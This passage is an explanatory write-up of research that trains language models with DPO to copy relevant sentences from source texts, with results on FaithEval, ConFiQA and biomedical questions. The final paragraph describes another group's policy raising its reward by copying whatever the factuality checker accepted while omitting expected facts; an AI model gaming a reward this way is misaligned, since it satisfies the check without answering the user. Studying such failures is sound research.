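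The researchers produced copied answers in three ways. One prompt extracts relevant sentences from the text and puts them in order, and another adds short transitions between them. In the third method, one model instance writes an answer and another suggests revisions until enough of the text is copied. The researchers removed candidates that were off topic, badly written or poorly supported, and a language model ranked the rest. They then used DPO to make the best copied answer more probable than ordinary ones. Training used only 365 questions with their source texts, and each question gave about five preference pairs.

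On FaithEval, whose passages contradict common knowledge, the trained Llama-3-8B chose the answer given in the passage 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. That comparison favours the new method, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from other parts of FaithEval. But on ConFiQA, which wasn't used in training, the trained model still followed altered passages 81% to 87% of the time, compared with 37% to 53% for a model prompted to rely on the passage. With unaltered passages, average accuracy over three models rose from 90.3% to 95.7%.

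These tests are multiple choice, so they measure whether the model relies on the passage, not whether it writes an informative answer. When asked to reason step by step, the trained model wrote a median of 126 tokens, compared with 199 for the ordinary prompt. Its density, the average length of the copied run that each word belongs to, rose from 2.7 to 10.5. A rival method that copied almost everything had a density of 50 but mentioned the right answer on FaithEval less than half as often, so selecting what to copy mattered.

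When the correct answer to a training question was known, Long and colleagues also added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to the end of some rejected ones. Without this step, accuracy often fell almost to the original model's level. Removing the copied responses from the training data lowered accuracy too, so both seem to contribute.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy needs a correct text that contains the answer. On biomedical questions where experts had readily agreed, the remedy raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9%. Where the experts had first disagreed, it raised accuracy only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell slightly. Ambiguous evidence may not contain a sentence that settles the question, and a model that copies from a mistaken source repeats the mistake.

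The two groups' results are compatible. Long and colleagues selected copied answers that were also relevant and readable, then trained briefly on a fixed set of pairs. Pham and colleagues' unpenalised policy could keep raising its reward by copying whatever the checker accepted, relevant or not. Pham and colleagues write that plain factuality rewards already suit applications that prefer verbatim quotation, but in their own run, Qwen's mostly copied answers left out most of the expected facts. A system meant to quote its sources would therefore still need a separate reward for answering the question.
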